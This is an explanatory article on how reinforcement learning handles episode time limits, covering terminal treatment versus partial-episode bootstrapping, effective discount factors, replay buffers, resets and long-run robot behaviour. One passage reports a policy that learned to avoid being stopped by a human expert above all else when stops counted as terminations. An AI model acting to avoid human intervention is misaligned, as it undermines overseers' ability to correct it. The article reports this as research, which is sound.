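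Such a controller can still be short-sighted if its horizon is too short. One remedy is to give the end of the plan a realistic value, often called a terminal cost, instead of zero. *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2022) calls the choice of this value critical, even though any error in it shrinks by a factor of γ with each step added to the horizon.

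In the Last Moment problem, the correct end values are 0 for the safe state and −10 for the trap. An agent that uses them values a jump at 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 even with one step left, so it waits at every clock reading. With γ = 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, even end values that are off by up to 1 point reduce the horizon needed for the 1% guarantee from 73 steps to 51. Partial-episode bootstrapping makes the same correction during training.

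### When looping through a countdown helps

A policy that changes with time can be safer than a fixed one when the calculations contain errors, even though a fixed policy is optimal for an endless discounted problem. In *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, Scherrer and Lesner (2012) studied backward induction in which each step adds an error of up to ε to the values. If the last policy calculated is run forever, as is usual, the loss can approach 2γε/(1 − γ)². Scherrer and Lesner instead loop through the most recent policies, one per step, starting with the last one calculated and working backward. With a long enough loop, this reduces the bound on the loss to 2γε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, the bound falls from 19,800ε to 198ε.

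One of their examples shows why. The states form a numbered row, and the agent should walk down to state 1, where it can rest without penalty. Resting in any other state incurs a penalty. Errors in the calculation can produce a series of policies that each rest in exactly one wrong state, with a different wrong state for each policy. If the agent starts in one policy's wrong state and follows that policy forever, it incurs a penalty on every step, but if it loops through the policies, it incurs only one, because the next policy moves it on.

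This loop is a countdown that restarts, the same setting in which the Last Moment agent went into the trap. But Scherrer and Lesner compute their policies for the endless problem, using backward induction only to get closer to that problem's values, and their loop can leave out the earliest policies. If the calculation runs for 100 steps and the loop uses the last 10 policies, the clock reads 100 down to 91 and then starts again. In that loop, the Last Moment agent never sees a reading of 1, so it never jumps.

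Their theorem also covers a loop through all 100 policies. If the calculation started with end values of zero, that loop includes the jump, and the agent loses 8 points on step 100. The guarantee still holds because it concerns the return from the first step, where discounting reduces that loss to 0.0002.

### Training with random time limits

A trainer who expects the policy to run for unknown lengths of time can vary the limit during training. If the agent can see the limit, it learns to respond to many clock readings in many situations. Pong, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Models*, trained agents to get as close as possible to a goal in a given number of steps. For each recorded step of experience, they drew that number at random between zero and a maximum and calculated what the agent should learn from it, so the same step could teach the agent about both short and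 long horizons. In a test in which an arm pushed an object, too low a maximum hurt performance and too high a maximum slowed learning. After training, an operator can choose any of the trained readings, up to that maximum.

Hiding a random limit has a different effect, which depends on the distribution of episode lengths. Suppose every step of the Last Moment problem has a 90% chance of leading to another. Without discounting, a jump is worth 1 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −8, the same as in the endless problem with γ = 0.9. The chance of ending is the same on every step, so the agent gains nothing by counting steps. Training this way prepares it for an endless discounted task.

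Other distributions leave a deadline in place. If the limit is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, an agent that reaches step 10 knows that this step is the last, so it should jump. If it counts steps, it will also jump on step 10 of a run with no limit. In *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023) proved that random episode lengths are equivalent to a general form of discounting, in which the weights on rewards need not shrink by the same factor at each step. In this example, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on, falling by 0.1 at each step until they reach zero.

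So the average length is not enough to predict the resulting policy. Iida and Mori (1996), in *Markov Decision Processes with Random Horizon*, calculated the best first order of stock for a shop whose product might be withdrawn at an unknown time. The best order rose with the average time to withdrawal but fell as that time became more variable. With the most variable distribution they tried, which carried a high risk of very early withdrawal, the best first order was 5 items whether the average was 2 periods or 50. They also constructed a problem in which no fixed rule is optimal, even one that chooses at random.

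*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi et al., 2025) applies random limits to language models that reason in text before answering. The method cuts the model's reasoning at several lengths, up to eight in the experiments, and scores the answer that each shortened version supports. The reward weights each score by how likely that length is. If the lengths were 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, all equally likely, an insight at token 5,000 could improve only half of the scores. The reward therefore favors early progress, much as discounting would.

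*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) criticises this method for using a fixed distribution of lengths, which does not adapt as the model's abilities change during training. An adaptive distribution could make better use of training, but it would still have a maximum length, and the model would earn no reward for reasoning beyond it.

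## What does training teach an agent that cannot see the clock?

An agent without a clock can't count down to a time limit, but the limit can still affect what it learns. The effect comes from the value the training code assigns to the future when a time-out interrupts an episode.

### Two targets for the last step

On an ordinary step, a bootstrapping algorithm moves its estimate for the state just left part of the way towards a target of r + γV(s′), where r is the reward and s′ the next state. At a time-out, the target y depends on the trainer's choice:

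$$y = r \quad \text{(terminal treatment)}$$

$$y = r + \gamma V(s') \quad \text{(partial-episode bootstrapping)}$$

The older and newer formulas in Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* differ by one word. The older one multiplies the value of the next state by (1 − done), which is zero after any kind of ending. The newer one replaces "done" with "terminated", so the factor is zero only after a termination.

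Under terminal treatment, an agent learns the same thing from a time-out as from a fatal fall. Towers and colleagues explain that, in theory, a termination takes the agent into a state it can never leave, where every reward is zero. Terminal treatment treats a healthy robot in mid-stride as if it had entered that state, because it has reached step 1,000. Under partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent learns that a state is worth as much at the time limit as at any other moment. The simulator still resets the robot, but the agent never learns from the jump between the last state of one episode and the first state of the next.

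*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this distinction the most consequential implementation detail and warns that the wrong choice corrupts learning updates near the ends of episodes. An agent without a clock keeps one estimate for each state, whether it reaches that state early or late, so an error at the end of an episode also changes how it acts at the start.

### A small chance of death on every step

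Let p(s) be the share of visits to state s that fall on the last step of an episode. Under terminal treatment, a fraction p(s) of the targets for that state leave out the future and the rest include it. The estimate settles at their average:

$$V(s) = r + \gamma\,(1 - p(s))\,V(s')$$

If the agent visits its states evenly throughout an episode of T steps, p(s) is 1/T everywhere. The equation is then the one for an endless task with a smaller discount factor:

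$$\gamma_{eff} = \gamma\left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right)$$

To an agent that cannot see the clock, a time-out looks like a 1/T chance that the episode will end at each step. Mandal and colleagues' work on random episode lengths implies that this constant risk has the same effect as ordinary discounting.

For γ = 0.99, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ_eff) changes as follows.

| Time limit in training | Effective discount factor | Effective horizon |
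|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 100 steps |
| 1,000 steps | 0.989 | 91 steps |
| 100 steps | 0.980 | 50 steps |
| 10 steps | 0.891 | 9 steps |

Choosing a larger γ does not avoid this. With γ = 0.999, the horizon would be 1,000 steps without a time limit, but 100-step episodes reduce it to 91. Without discounting, the horizon is T.

An agent that cannot see the clock is equally short-sighted at every step, so removing the time limit does not change its behavior. An operator can fix the clock input at a safe value for an agent that sees it, but would have to retrain one that cannot.

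When rewards are negative, the error makes the future look better than it is. If the agent loses 1 point at every step, being stuck forever has a value of −100 with γ = 0.99. An agent trained in 100-step episodes learns a value of about −50, because each time-out appears to end the penalties.

Building interruptions into the discount factor makes sense if they will continue after training. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, studied agents that an outside observer may interrupt, such as a self-driving car whose passenger takes over because the ride is uncomfortable. Their method estimates the probability of an interruption and includes it in the discount factor. Treating a time limit as a terminal state makes a similar adjustment by accident, even though the time limits will stop when training ends.

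### How much difference does it make?

A robot that always falls within 50 steps never reaches a 1,000-step limit, so how training treats time-outs makes no difference to it. As the robot improves, it starts to reach the limit. In Pardo and colleagues' experiments with simulated walking robots, agents without a clock often kept up with time-aware agents at first and then levelled off. The researchers attribute this to time-outs becoming more frequent as the agents became more skilled.

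With a limit of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the calculated effect is small, equivalent to lowering γ to 0.989. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots to compare the choices that programmers make. How time-outs were handled did not seem to affect performance, and they suggest this was probably because all five tasks had a limit of 1,000 steps.

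Other researchers did find an effect with limits of that length. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from bootstrapping at time-outs, particularly for Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that reach the limit more readily than others. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained four-legged robots in episodes of 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps. They bootstrapped at time-outs because mishandled resets can worsen the value estimates.

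The effective discount factor may therefore understate the harm. It describes the average target, but a learning algorithm must also handle variation around it. For a robot that earns 1 point per step and never falls, the target is about 91 on 999 steps out of 1,000 and 1 on the last. Rudin and colleagues point out that the value estimator can learn to predict a fall but not a time-out, because their robots do not observe the time. So each time-out produces a large error that training cannot remove. How much this hurts may depend on the algorithm, which could explain why the results differ.

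### Two goals on a grid

Short-sightedness can change which goal an agent pursues. Pardo and colleagues showed this in a grid problem with a three-step limit, a 1-point penalty per move, and goals worth 50 and 20 points. They trained agents with γ = 0.99 that started in random cells and moved at random while learning, so about a third of the visits to any cell fell on the last step.

Under terminal treatment, an agent without a clock learns this value for a cell that is not next to a goal:

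$$V(s) = -1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.99 \times V(s')$$

Here s′ is the best neighbouring cell. Moving into the large goal earns 50 − 1 = 49 and ends the episode, so the time limit does not affect that value. The other cells' values can then be calculated one cell at a time.

| Moves to the large goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clock, terminal treatment | 49 | 31.3 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
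| No clock, partial-episode bootstrapping | 49 | 47.5 | 46.0 | 44.6 |
| Clock showing three steps left | 49 | 47.5 | 46.0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent stands next to the small goal, which is worth 20 − 1 = 19, and the large goal is four moves away. If it was trained with terminal treatment, it takes the small goal because it values the large one at only 12.0. If it was trained with partial-episode bootstrapping, it values the large goal at 44.6 and walks to it. In Pardo and colleagues' experiment, the agent trained with terminal treatment always went for the closest goal, and the one trained with bootstrapping always went for the more rewarding one.

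The gap would widen on a larger grid. By the same formulas, the large goal on its own would be worth approaching from at most seven moves away under terminal treatment and from up to 40 under bootstrapping.

Treating the time limit as terminal also gives the wrong answer for a timed task. An agent four moves from the large goal with three steps left should stand still, but without a clock it learns a value of 12.0 and moves toward the goal. Bootstrapping causes this error by passing value from cell to cell. One episode includes a short walk from some cell to the goal, and another includes a short walk from the agent's position to that cell. The algorithm joins the two walks, although no single episode is long enough for both. Pardo and colleagues call this a leakage of value to out-of-reach states.

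### Learning from complete returns

Monte Carlo methods avoid this leakage because they compute the target after the episode ends, from the rewards the agent received and not from the estimates for other states. They can still make an agent short-sighted if the target leaves out the rewards that would have followed a time-out.

In the grid problem, suppose the agent always heads for the large goal and is equally likely to have one, two or three steps left. From three moves away, it reaches the goal only if it has three steps left. Its average return is (46.0 − 2.0 − 1)/3, or about 14.3, compared with 19.7 from bootstrapping with terminal treatment. From four moves away, it never reaches the goal and loses about 2 points on average. The agent would therefore learn not to head for a goal it could easily reach if the episode continued.

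The same thing happens to the robot that earns 1 point per step for staying upright. With 100-step episodes and γ = 0.99, its complete (Monte Carlo) returns average about 37 points across the steps of an episode. Bootstrapping that treats the time limit as terminal gives 50, and the true value without a limit is 100. The Monte Carlo estimate is lower than the bootstrapped one because a robot observed at a random moment has, on average, about half the episode left, whereas a constant 1/T chance of death per step would leave it an average of T steps, however long it had survived.

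A trainer can recover the missing rewards by letting episodes run on. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends episodes past their nominal limit until the remaining rewards are too small to matter. If no reward exceeds r_max, then k extra steps leave out at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{k}\, r_{max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, an episode must run 459 steps past its time limit to ensure that the rewards still left out would add less than 1 point to the discounted return measured from the limit. Those steps add less than half to the length of a 1,000-step episode, but they make a 100-step episode more than five times as long.

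A similar bias can arise when people evaluate a trained policy from recordings. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) considers robots that handle objects and may run out of time before they finish. If the evaluator assumes that a robot that ran out of time would never have reached its goal, every state in that episode counts as the start of a failure, even if the robot was making progress. The paper's method uses a value function learned from part of the data to estimate how the unfinished episodes would have gone.

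### When the state reveals the time

The effective discount factor is the same for all states only if they are all equally likely to occur on the last step. Suppose instead that a runner always starts from the same line, covers 1 metre per step and can observe its position. It earns 1 point per step, and each training episode ends after 300 steps.

The runner's step from the 299-metre mark now always ends in a time-out, so p(s) is 1 there. Under terminal treatment with γ = 0.99, the runner learns a value of 1 for that position, 1.99 for the one before it, and so on back to about 95 for the starting line. These are exactly the values for a race with a real deadline. Position now indicates the time, so the runner learns that places it reaches late are nearly worthless, even though it could have kept running from them.

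Such a runner can learn to dive for the line, as Hopper did with an explicit clock. But it would dive near the 300-metre mark, whenever it got there. If it started at 250 metres, it should dive after about 50 steps. It should never dive on a treadmill that kept its measured position at zero.

The agent may also learn to avoid the places where time-outs happen. If the runner could earn its point by jogging on the spot, this would look slightly better than moving forward, because the runner would stay where the learned values are higher. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports a similar effect when a human expert could stop a robot. With each stop treated as a termination, the policy learned to avoid being stopped above all else, and its success rate at its actual task collapsed. The researchers had set the reward for the intervention to zero, but losing all later rewards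 was enough of a penalty. They therefore treat a stop as a truncation and bootstrap from the next state.

Agents pick up features that track progress through an episode. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving right. When they mapped which parts of the screen most influenced the agent's choices, the map highlighted the timer in the corner and background objects such as clouds, which scroll past as Sonic advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached the target score on the training levels.

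This worked because the levels hardly varied from one attempt to the next, so the time was a good guide to where Sonic was and what to do. It did not carry over to new levels. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard during training, average scores on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The experiment shows that agents will use a clock if it helps them earn rewards, but they did not test whether these agents learned to expect a time-out.

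The way a trainer collects data can also spread time-outs unevenly across updates. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) studies systems that run many copies of a simulation at once and update the policy after every few steps. If all the copies start together, each update uses data from only one part of the episode. With 1,000-step episodes and an update every 25 steps, 39 updates in a row would contain no time-outs. In the fortieth, every copy would time out, so 1 step in 25 would appear to end the task. For that update, the calculation above gives an effective horizon of about 20 steps.

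Bharthulwar and colleagues addressed a broader problem, in which the agent forgets what it learned about one part of an episode while training on the others. Starting the copies at different points in the episode made learning faster and more stable in simple test problems and simulated robotics tasks. It would also spread time-outs evenly across updates, but treating those time-outs as terminal would still make the agent short-sighted.

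### Old experience goes stale

Many algorithms store the agent's past steps in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of them. Treating time-outs as terminal causes a particular problem for these algorithms, because where the time-outs happen depends on the policy that collected the steps.

Suppose an agent has to cross a grid to a goal and loses 1 point per step. Early in training, it wanders near the start until time runs out. Terminal treatment gives those last steps a target of −1, as if the agent had no further to go. If the goal is 40 steps away, the true value is about −40 without discounting. Later, the agent leaves the starting area quickly and no longer times out there, but the old records remain in the buffer, longer if the buffer is larger, and keep making the area look better than it is. Partial-episode bootstrapping avoids this error because the algorithm uses its current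 estimate for the next state each time it uses a record.

Pardo and colleagues tested this explanation on a grid problem from *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (Zhang and Sutton, 2017), which had reported that large replay buffers can badly hurt learning. They found the same result when they limited episodes to 200 steps and treated time-outs as terminal, averaging over 30 runs for each setting. When they bootstrapped at time-outs instead, the agent learned much faster and buffer size made almost no difference.

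Zhang and Sutton then revised their paper, thanking Pardo's group for pointing out the error. They bootstrapped at time-outs and raised the grid problem's limit to 5,000 steps so that few episodes would reach it. Larger buffers still slowed learning. Among agents that stored their values in a table, the one with room for 100 steps learned fastest, and learning slowed as the buffer grew to 100,000. A buffer of a million steps, large enough to hold the whole experiment, did better than the 100,000-step buffer but still worse than the smallest.

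Their explanation does not involve time-outs. If an algorithm samples one stored step at a time from a buffer of size m, the chance that it uses a new step within the next k samples is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^k$$

For k = 100, this is 63% with a buffer of 100 but only 0.1% with a buffer of 100,000. An important discovery may therefore take a long time to influence an agent with a large buffer. When Zhang and Sutton added the newest step to every batch, the table-based agents learned at similar speeds whatever their buffer size. Mishandled time-outs had exaggerated the harm done by large buffers, but they did not account for all of it.

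### What if nobody has seen what comes next?

Partial-episode bootstrapping replaces an incorrect zero with an estimate that may also be incorrect. The runner that always starts from the same line reaches 300 metres only at the time-out. The algorithm uses its estimate of the value at 300 metres to train the value of the position before it, but never observes a step from 300 metres that could correct that estimate.

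If the algorithm stores values in a table that starts at zero, the value at 300 metres stays at zero. Bootstrapping therefore gives the previous position a target of r + γ × 0 = r, the same as treating the time limit as terminal.

A neural network will instead extrapolate from similar positions. If it gives 300 metres the same value as 299 metres, both settle at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. This value is correct if the track continues and far too high if there is a pit at 310 metres, but the training data would be the same in both cases.

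These errors can grow without limit if the agent favors states whose values it overestimates. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn from recorded data and from short practice runs in a simulator built from those data. Each run starts from a recorded state and stops after a few steps. Some states can occur only at the end of a run, so the algorithm uses their estimated values to update its estimates for earlier states but never updates the values themselves. Because the agent prefers actions with high estimated values, it heads for whichever of these final states the network overestimates. Its other estimates then rise too, and it never receives the experience that would correct them.

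In a simple test, an agent learned to move around a 2D plane in practice runs of 10 steps, although the full task lasted 30. Its performance improved at first, but then it began ignoring the rewards and heading for an arbitrary spot at the edge of its reach. The problem disappeared when Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values for the states that only the last step could reach, which made up just 0.4% of the states encountered in training.

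Sims and colleagues also replaced the learned simulator with a perfect one on standard robot tasks. A leading method's scores on three datasets for a simulated walker fell from between 88 and 115 to below 8, where 100 is roughly expert performance. For HalfCheetah, the scores barely changed on two of three datasets. Existing methods penalise the agent for going where the simulator is uncertain. Sims and colleagues argue that this penalty, which vanishes with a perfect simulator, had been keeping the agent away from the edge by accident.

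Bootstrapping from a state whose own value is never trained can cause errors even when the policy is fixed. In *Endpoint Replay*, Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026) recorded 1,000 steps from an agent with a fixed policy and trained value estimators on about 100 records selected from them. In one version, each record was an isolated single step, so its end state was usually not the start of any other record. The error in the values of those end states grew during training. In another version, each record covered ten steps and began where the previous one ended, so every end state except true terminations was also a starting state. This estimator learned the correct values, although it bootstrapped from the same states.

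Pardo and colleagues recognise that their method needs reliable estimates and recommend starting episodes from sufficiently varied states. If some runners start at 150 metres and others at 290, 300 metres falls in the middle of an episode, and the algorithm can learn what happens after it. In many tasks, states recur even without varied starts. A hopping robot's posture and speed at step 300 are much like those at step 150, which helps explain how agents trained in short episodes can hop for hours.

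Varied starts are not always enough. Sims and colleagues started their agents from many different recorded states, and the agents still found places they could reach only on the last step. The starting states have to cover the places where episodes end, and those places change as the policy learns to travel further. Some conditions are also hard to create at the start of an episode. A trainer can place a simulated robot at 290 metres, but may not think to give it motors as hot as they would be after an hour's running, or to start a language model partway through a text longer than any in its training.

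When the trainer can't provide such experience, a cautious estimate may be safer than an optimistic one. Sims and colleagues train several value estimators and use the lowest estimate in each target. The estimates tend to be similar for familiar states and to differ for states where experience has never corrected them, so the agent has little reason to seek out those states. This prevented the collapse in their tests with a perfect simulator. But the method penalizes a lack of evidence rather than danger itself, so it may also lead an agent to avoid a good stretch of track.

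## Do agents trained in short episodes keep working when the episodes stop?

Some agents keep working for thousands of times longer than any episode they trained in. Others fail, for two main reasons. The agent may have learned wrong values because training treated each time-out as if no reward could follow it, which partial-episode bootstrapping fixes. Or the agent may get into situations it never met in training because the reset always came first, and bootstrapping can't fix this.

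An experiment can separate the effects of learned value estimates from those of unfamiliar states by changing one thing at a time. If two agents train in identical episodes and differ only in how the code treats a time-out, any difference in their behavior comes from the value estimates they learned. If a policy works from its usual starting states but fails from others, the likely cause is that those other states are unfamiliar.

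### Two hours of hopping

Pardo and colleagues trained PPO agents on Hopper and on Walker, a similar simulated robot with two legs. Two groups trained in episodes of 300 steps, one with terminal treatment and the other with partial-episode bootstrapping. A third group trained with terminal treatment and the standard limit of 1,000 steps. They then let each agent run until it fell or reached a million steps. The agents trained with bootstrapping clearly outperformed the others, which suggests that short episodes are enough if training handles time-outs correctly.

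The comparison suggests that wrong values were the cause, but its score, the discounted return, was a poor measure of endurance. With γ = 0.99, a robot that earns a steady reward collects 95% of its return in the first 300 steps, so a robot that fell at step 1,000 would score almost the same as one that hopped forever. The advantage of bootstrapping must have come mostly from better movement early in the run. This fits the calculation that treating the time limit as terminal makes an agent short-sighted on every step, not just near the limit.

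A Hopper trained with bootstrapping in episodes of only 200 steps, or about 1.6 seconds, provides better evidence of endurance. It hopped for at least a million steps, 5,000 times the length of a training episode, and Pardo and colleagues published a video of "more than two hours of hopping". To last that long, a robot needs a chance of falling of about one in a million or less at each step. With a chance of one in 10,000, it would still complete 98% of its training episodes but would fall after about 80 seconds on average, so success in short episodes can't show that a policy will last for hours.

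Pardo and colleagues designed a task, the Infinite Cube Pusher, that gives a fairer measure of long runs. The agent controls a ball that pushes a cube around a walled floor. Each time the cube touches a target, the agent earns 1 point and the target moves elsewhere, so the task never ends. The agents trained for 50 steps at a time, usually long enough to reach one target, and then ran for 1,000 steps. Counted without discounting, the agents trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the others.

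The effective discount factor may explain this. Suppose each target takes 40 steps to reach. With γ = 0.99, an endless series of targets is worth about 2.0 points at the start. Terminal treatment with 50-step episodes lowers the effective discount factor to 0.970, which reduces the estimated value of the same series to 0.4 points. Unfamiliar states probably matter less in this task, because after each success the agent faces much the same problem as at the start of an episode.

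Policies that learn from demonstrations can also keep working beyond the horizon used in training. *SeedPolicy* (2026) reports that its method for simulated robot arms completed tasks that took more than a minute, and that successful runs could be much longer than the training horizon.

### Legged robots

Researchers who train legged robots use the same fix. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues compared training four-legged robots with and without bootstrapping at the 20-second limit. The robots could learn to walk without it, but bootstrapping raised the total reward by roughly 10% to 20% on both flat and rough ground and greatly reduced the error in the value estimates.

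Rudin and colleagues collected data in a way that made time-outs hard to ignore. Each simulated robot took only 24 steps between policy updates, so a full episode of 1,000 steps spanned about 42 updates. The researchers found that many other programs avoided the problem by assuming that time-outs never happened, or happened only on the last step of a batch.

These rewards come from training, so they don't show what happens after 20 seconds. Rudin and colleagues also ran a policy on a real ANYmal, which walked up and down stairs and over obstacles, but they don't report how long it walked. The limit probably would not matter much. The policy receives the robot's speeds, joint positions and previous actions, the direction of gravity, and the height of the ground nearby. None of these inputs has to change steadily as the robot walks, so the policy has no obvious way to track how much time has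 passed. On similar ground, a robot that has walked for an hour should receive much the same inputs as one that has walked for ten seconds, unless its motors or sensors have started to behave differently.

Later software for legged robots has kept the fix. *RSL-RL* (Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that grew out of this work and now connects to several widely used simulators. Its version of PPO handles time-outs properly. The library can also end some episodes early at random when training begins, so that thousands of simulated robots don't reset together. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py* sets a 20-second episode and reports time-outs to the learning algorithm by default. *PROOF* (2026), a paper on walking over difficult terrain, also treats its 20-second limit as a truncation. It counts an episode as a failure only if the robot tips over or its body hits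 something.

Bootstrapping at time limits has spread beyond legged robots. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it standard for algorithms that learn from stored experience. General-purpose code is less consistent. In the GitHub discussion *PPO Implementation Ignores Time Limits*, one commenter replies that correct handling does not usually make a significant difference. Andrychowicz and colleagues found the same with limits of 1,000 steps, but relying on this would be risky when training in episodes of 50 steps.

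### Getting the repair right with stored experience

Rudin and colleagues calculate the value of the last state once, when the robot times out. This works for PPO, which uses each batch of data immediately and then discards it. It works less well for Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which reuses old data from a replay buffer, because the stored value becomes less accurate as the policy and its value estimates change.

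Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, instead store the robot's last observation before the reset and recalculate its value each time they use the record. They had to modify the simulator's interface to do this, because by default it returned only the first observation after the reset. A program that bootstrapped from that observation would estimate the value of one episode's end from the start of the next.

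With this and several other changes, SAC matched or exceeded PPO's rewards on seven legged robots. The researchers did not test the time-out repair separately, so its contribution is unclear. They used γ = 0.97 for SAC, which gives an effective horizon of 33 steps. With 1,000-step episodes, treating time-outs as terminal would shorten that only to 32. The other changes, including narrower initial exploration and learning from several rewards at a time, may therefore account for most of the improvement.

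### When a fall is not the end

Training code usually treats a fall as a termination, but if someone always puts the robot back on its feet, a fall is only an interruption. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) compared the two treatments on five simulated robots with four learning algorithms. They removed the time limits, and they deducted 10 points and reset the robot after each fall or flip. One set of agents learned to maximise reward only up to the reset, while the other also counted rewards after it. The researchers then ran both sets for 10,000 steps, with resets after falls.

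The agents that counted later rewards earned more per step in 16 of the 20 combinations of robot and algorithm, although some of the differences were within the noise. They usually did so by moving more aggressively and falling more often. With SAC, the simulated humanoid that counted later rewards earned 8.0 points per step and needed 164 resets, while the one that had learned to treat a fall as the end earned 6.2 points per step and needed only one or two.

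This experiment is about wrong values rather than unfamiliar states, but it tests the value after a fall, not after a time-out. The right value depends on what happens when the robot falls in use. The cautious humanoid gives up reward if someone always picks it up, while the aggressive one would soon be lying on the floor if nobody did.

*AGILE* (2026) also applies value estimates to failures, instead of a penalty that the trainer has to tune by hand. In five training runs in which a humanoid learned to stand up, this method led to fewer failures and more consistent results between runs. The same setting worked for all of *AGILE*'s tasks.

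### States that resets keep out of training

Wan and colleagues also trained agents with no resets at all, for 3 million steps. They chose or modified five tasks so that the robot could, in principle, recover from any situation. On three of them, none of the four algorithms learned a reasonable policy in most runs. Adding random resets, once every 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps on average, often helped a great deal. On Swimmer, a snake-like robot, SAC's advantage over random movement grew by 1,384%, but PPO's grew by only 9%. These figures use the best of the three reset rates, so they somewhat overstate how much resets would help at a typical rate.

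Swimmer had trouble partly because of how it measured an angle. During the first million steps, the angle of the robot's front segment drifted from 0 to −50 radians, or about eight full turns. The segment was then pointing in nearly the same direction as at the start, but the neural network received a number far outside the range it had received before. With frequent resets, the angle stayed near its starting value.

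Wan and colleagues tested this explanation by converting the angle to a number between −π and π, which did not change the physics or the task. Without any resets, three algorithms that learn from stored experience improved by 347% to 1,608%. So the agent had struggled largely because it kept receiving unfamiliar numbers. Better values at time-outs could not have solved this, because there were no time-outs.

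A Swimmer trained in short episodes might move well at first and then fail hours later, once its angle drifted outside the range it had seen in training. Wan and colleagues did not test this, because they scored each agent under the same reset conditions it had trained under. Hopper does not have this problem, because its postures and speeds recur. Before removing a time limit, a trainer can check whether any input keeps growing or drifting.

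Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, tested unfamiliar states more directly. A simulated gripper had to carry a mug to one of four places on a table. One agent trained with frequent resets to its usual starting states, and two others trained with very few resets. The researchers then started each policy from states spread evenly across the task. Performance fell by 37.4% for the agent with frequent resets, 14.3% for the one that had learned a second policy for undoing its own work, and 2% for the one that had practised from a planned series of starting states.

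The frequent resets had kept the first agent close to its usual starting points and goals, so it had little practice elsewhere. The test changed where the policies started but not how long they ran. However, an agent can also end up in places it seldom visited in training during a long run without resets, and the first agent would be poorly prepared for them.

### Learning without resets

Sharma and colleagues' EARL benchmark mainly tests whether agents can learn with few resets, which is a different problem from running a trained policy without resets. A robot that is still learning to close a door must also open it again before it can practise, while a trained robot only has to close it.

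EARL has six simulated tasks and provides a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents with resets about a thousand times as often. The scores below are for three tasks where a perfect score is 1.

| Training method | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rare resets, ordinary learning | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
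| Rare resets, second policy that undoes the task | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rare resets, planned series of starting states | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

An agent that can learn to undo its work can do as well as, or better than, one with frequent resets. But every method with rare resets failed to insert the peg. Sharma and colleagues found that one of these agents spent much of its time with the peg stuck around the goal box, so it got little practice at picking the peg up from the table.

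In a separate experiment, SAC was trained on a running cheetah and a swimming fish, with resets every 1,000 to 200,000 steps, and each policy was tested for 1,000 steps. The cheetah's performance fell drastically as resets became rarer, even though it runs on an endless plane, where the time between resets should not matter in theory.

The researchers blamed long chains of bootstrapping, in which each value estimate depends on the next and errors can pass along the chain. They broke the chain by setting the next value to zero on every 1,000th step, even though nothing ended there. This deliberate use of terminal treatment largely solved the cheetah's problem. It did not help the fish, because changing the values did not provide the useful experience the fish lacked. The fish had to reach a target and then get away from it to practise again.

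The cheetah result complicates the case for partial-episode bootstrapping. Setting the future value to zero at a time limit is incorrect, but it can help if it makes learning more stable, and doing it once every 1,000 steps barely shortens the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, doing it once every 50 steps would cut the horizon from 100 steps to 34.

Wan and colleagues also found that making agents more far-sighted, by raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999, usually made performance worse. For the humanoid with resets after falls, the advantage over random movement shrank by 42% to 75%, depending on the algorithm. When rewards never stop, the values of all states share a large common part, equal to the average reward divided by 1 − γ. For a robot that earns 1 point per step, this is 1,000 points with γ = 0.999. The difference between a good posture and a slightly worse one may be only a few points,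 which estimation error can easily hide.

Reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward, reduced the problem. In the simulated robot tasks, the average improvement ranged from 8.5% for PPO to 158% for SAC, although most of SAC's figure comes from a huge gain on Swimmer. Reward centering makes the values easier to estimate without teaching the agent that the task ends.

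### Mistakes that nobody undoes

Some mistakes can't be undone, however well the agent has learned. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to move objects to positions near the edge of a table. If an object fell off, the arm could not reach it again. As the researchers moved the goals closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with a fallen object rose from 10% to 95% for agents without resets, but stayed at zero for agents with resets.

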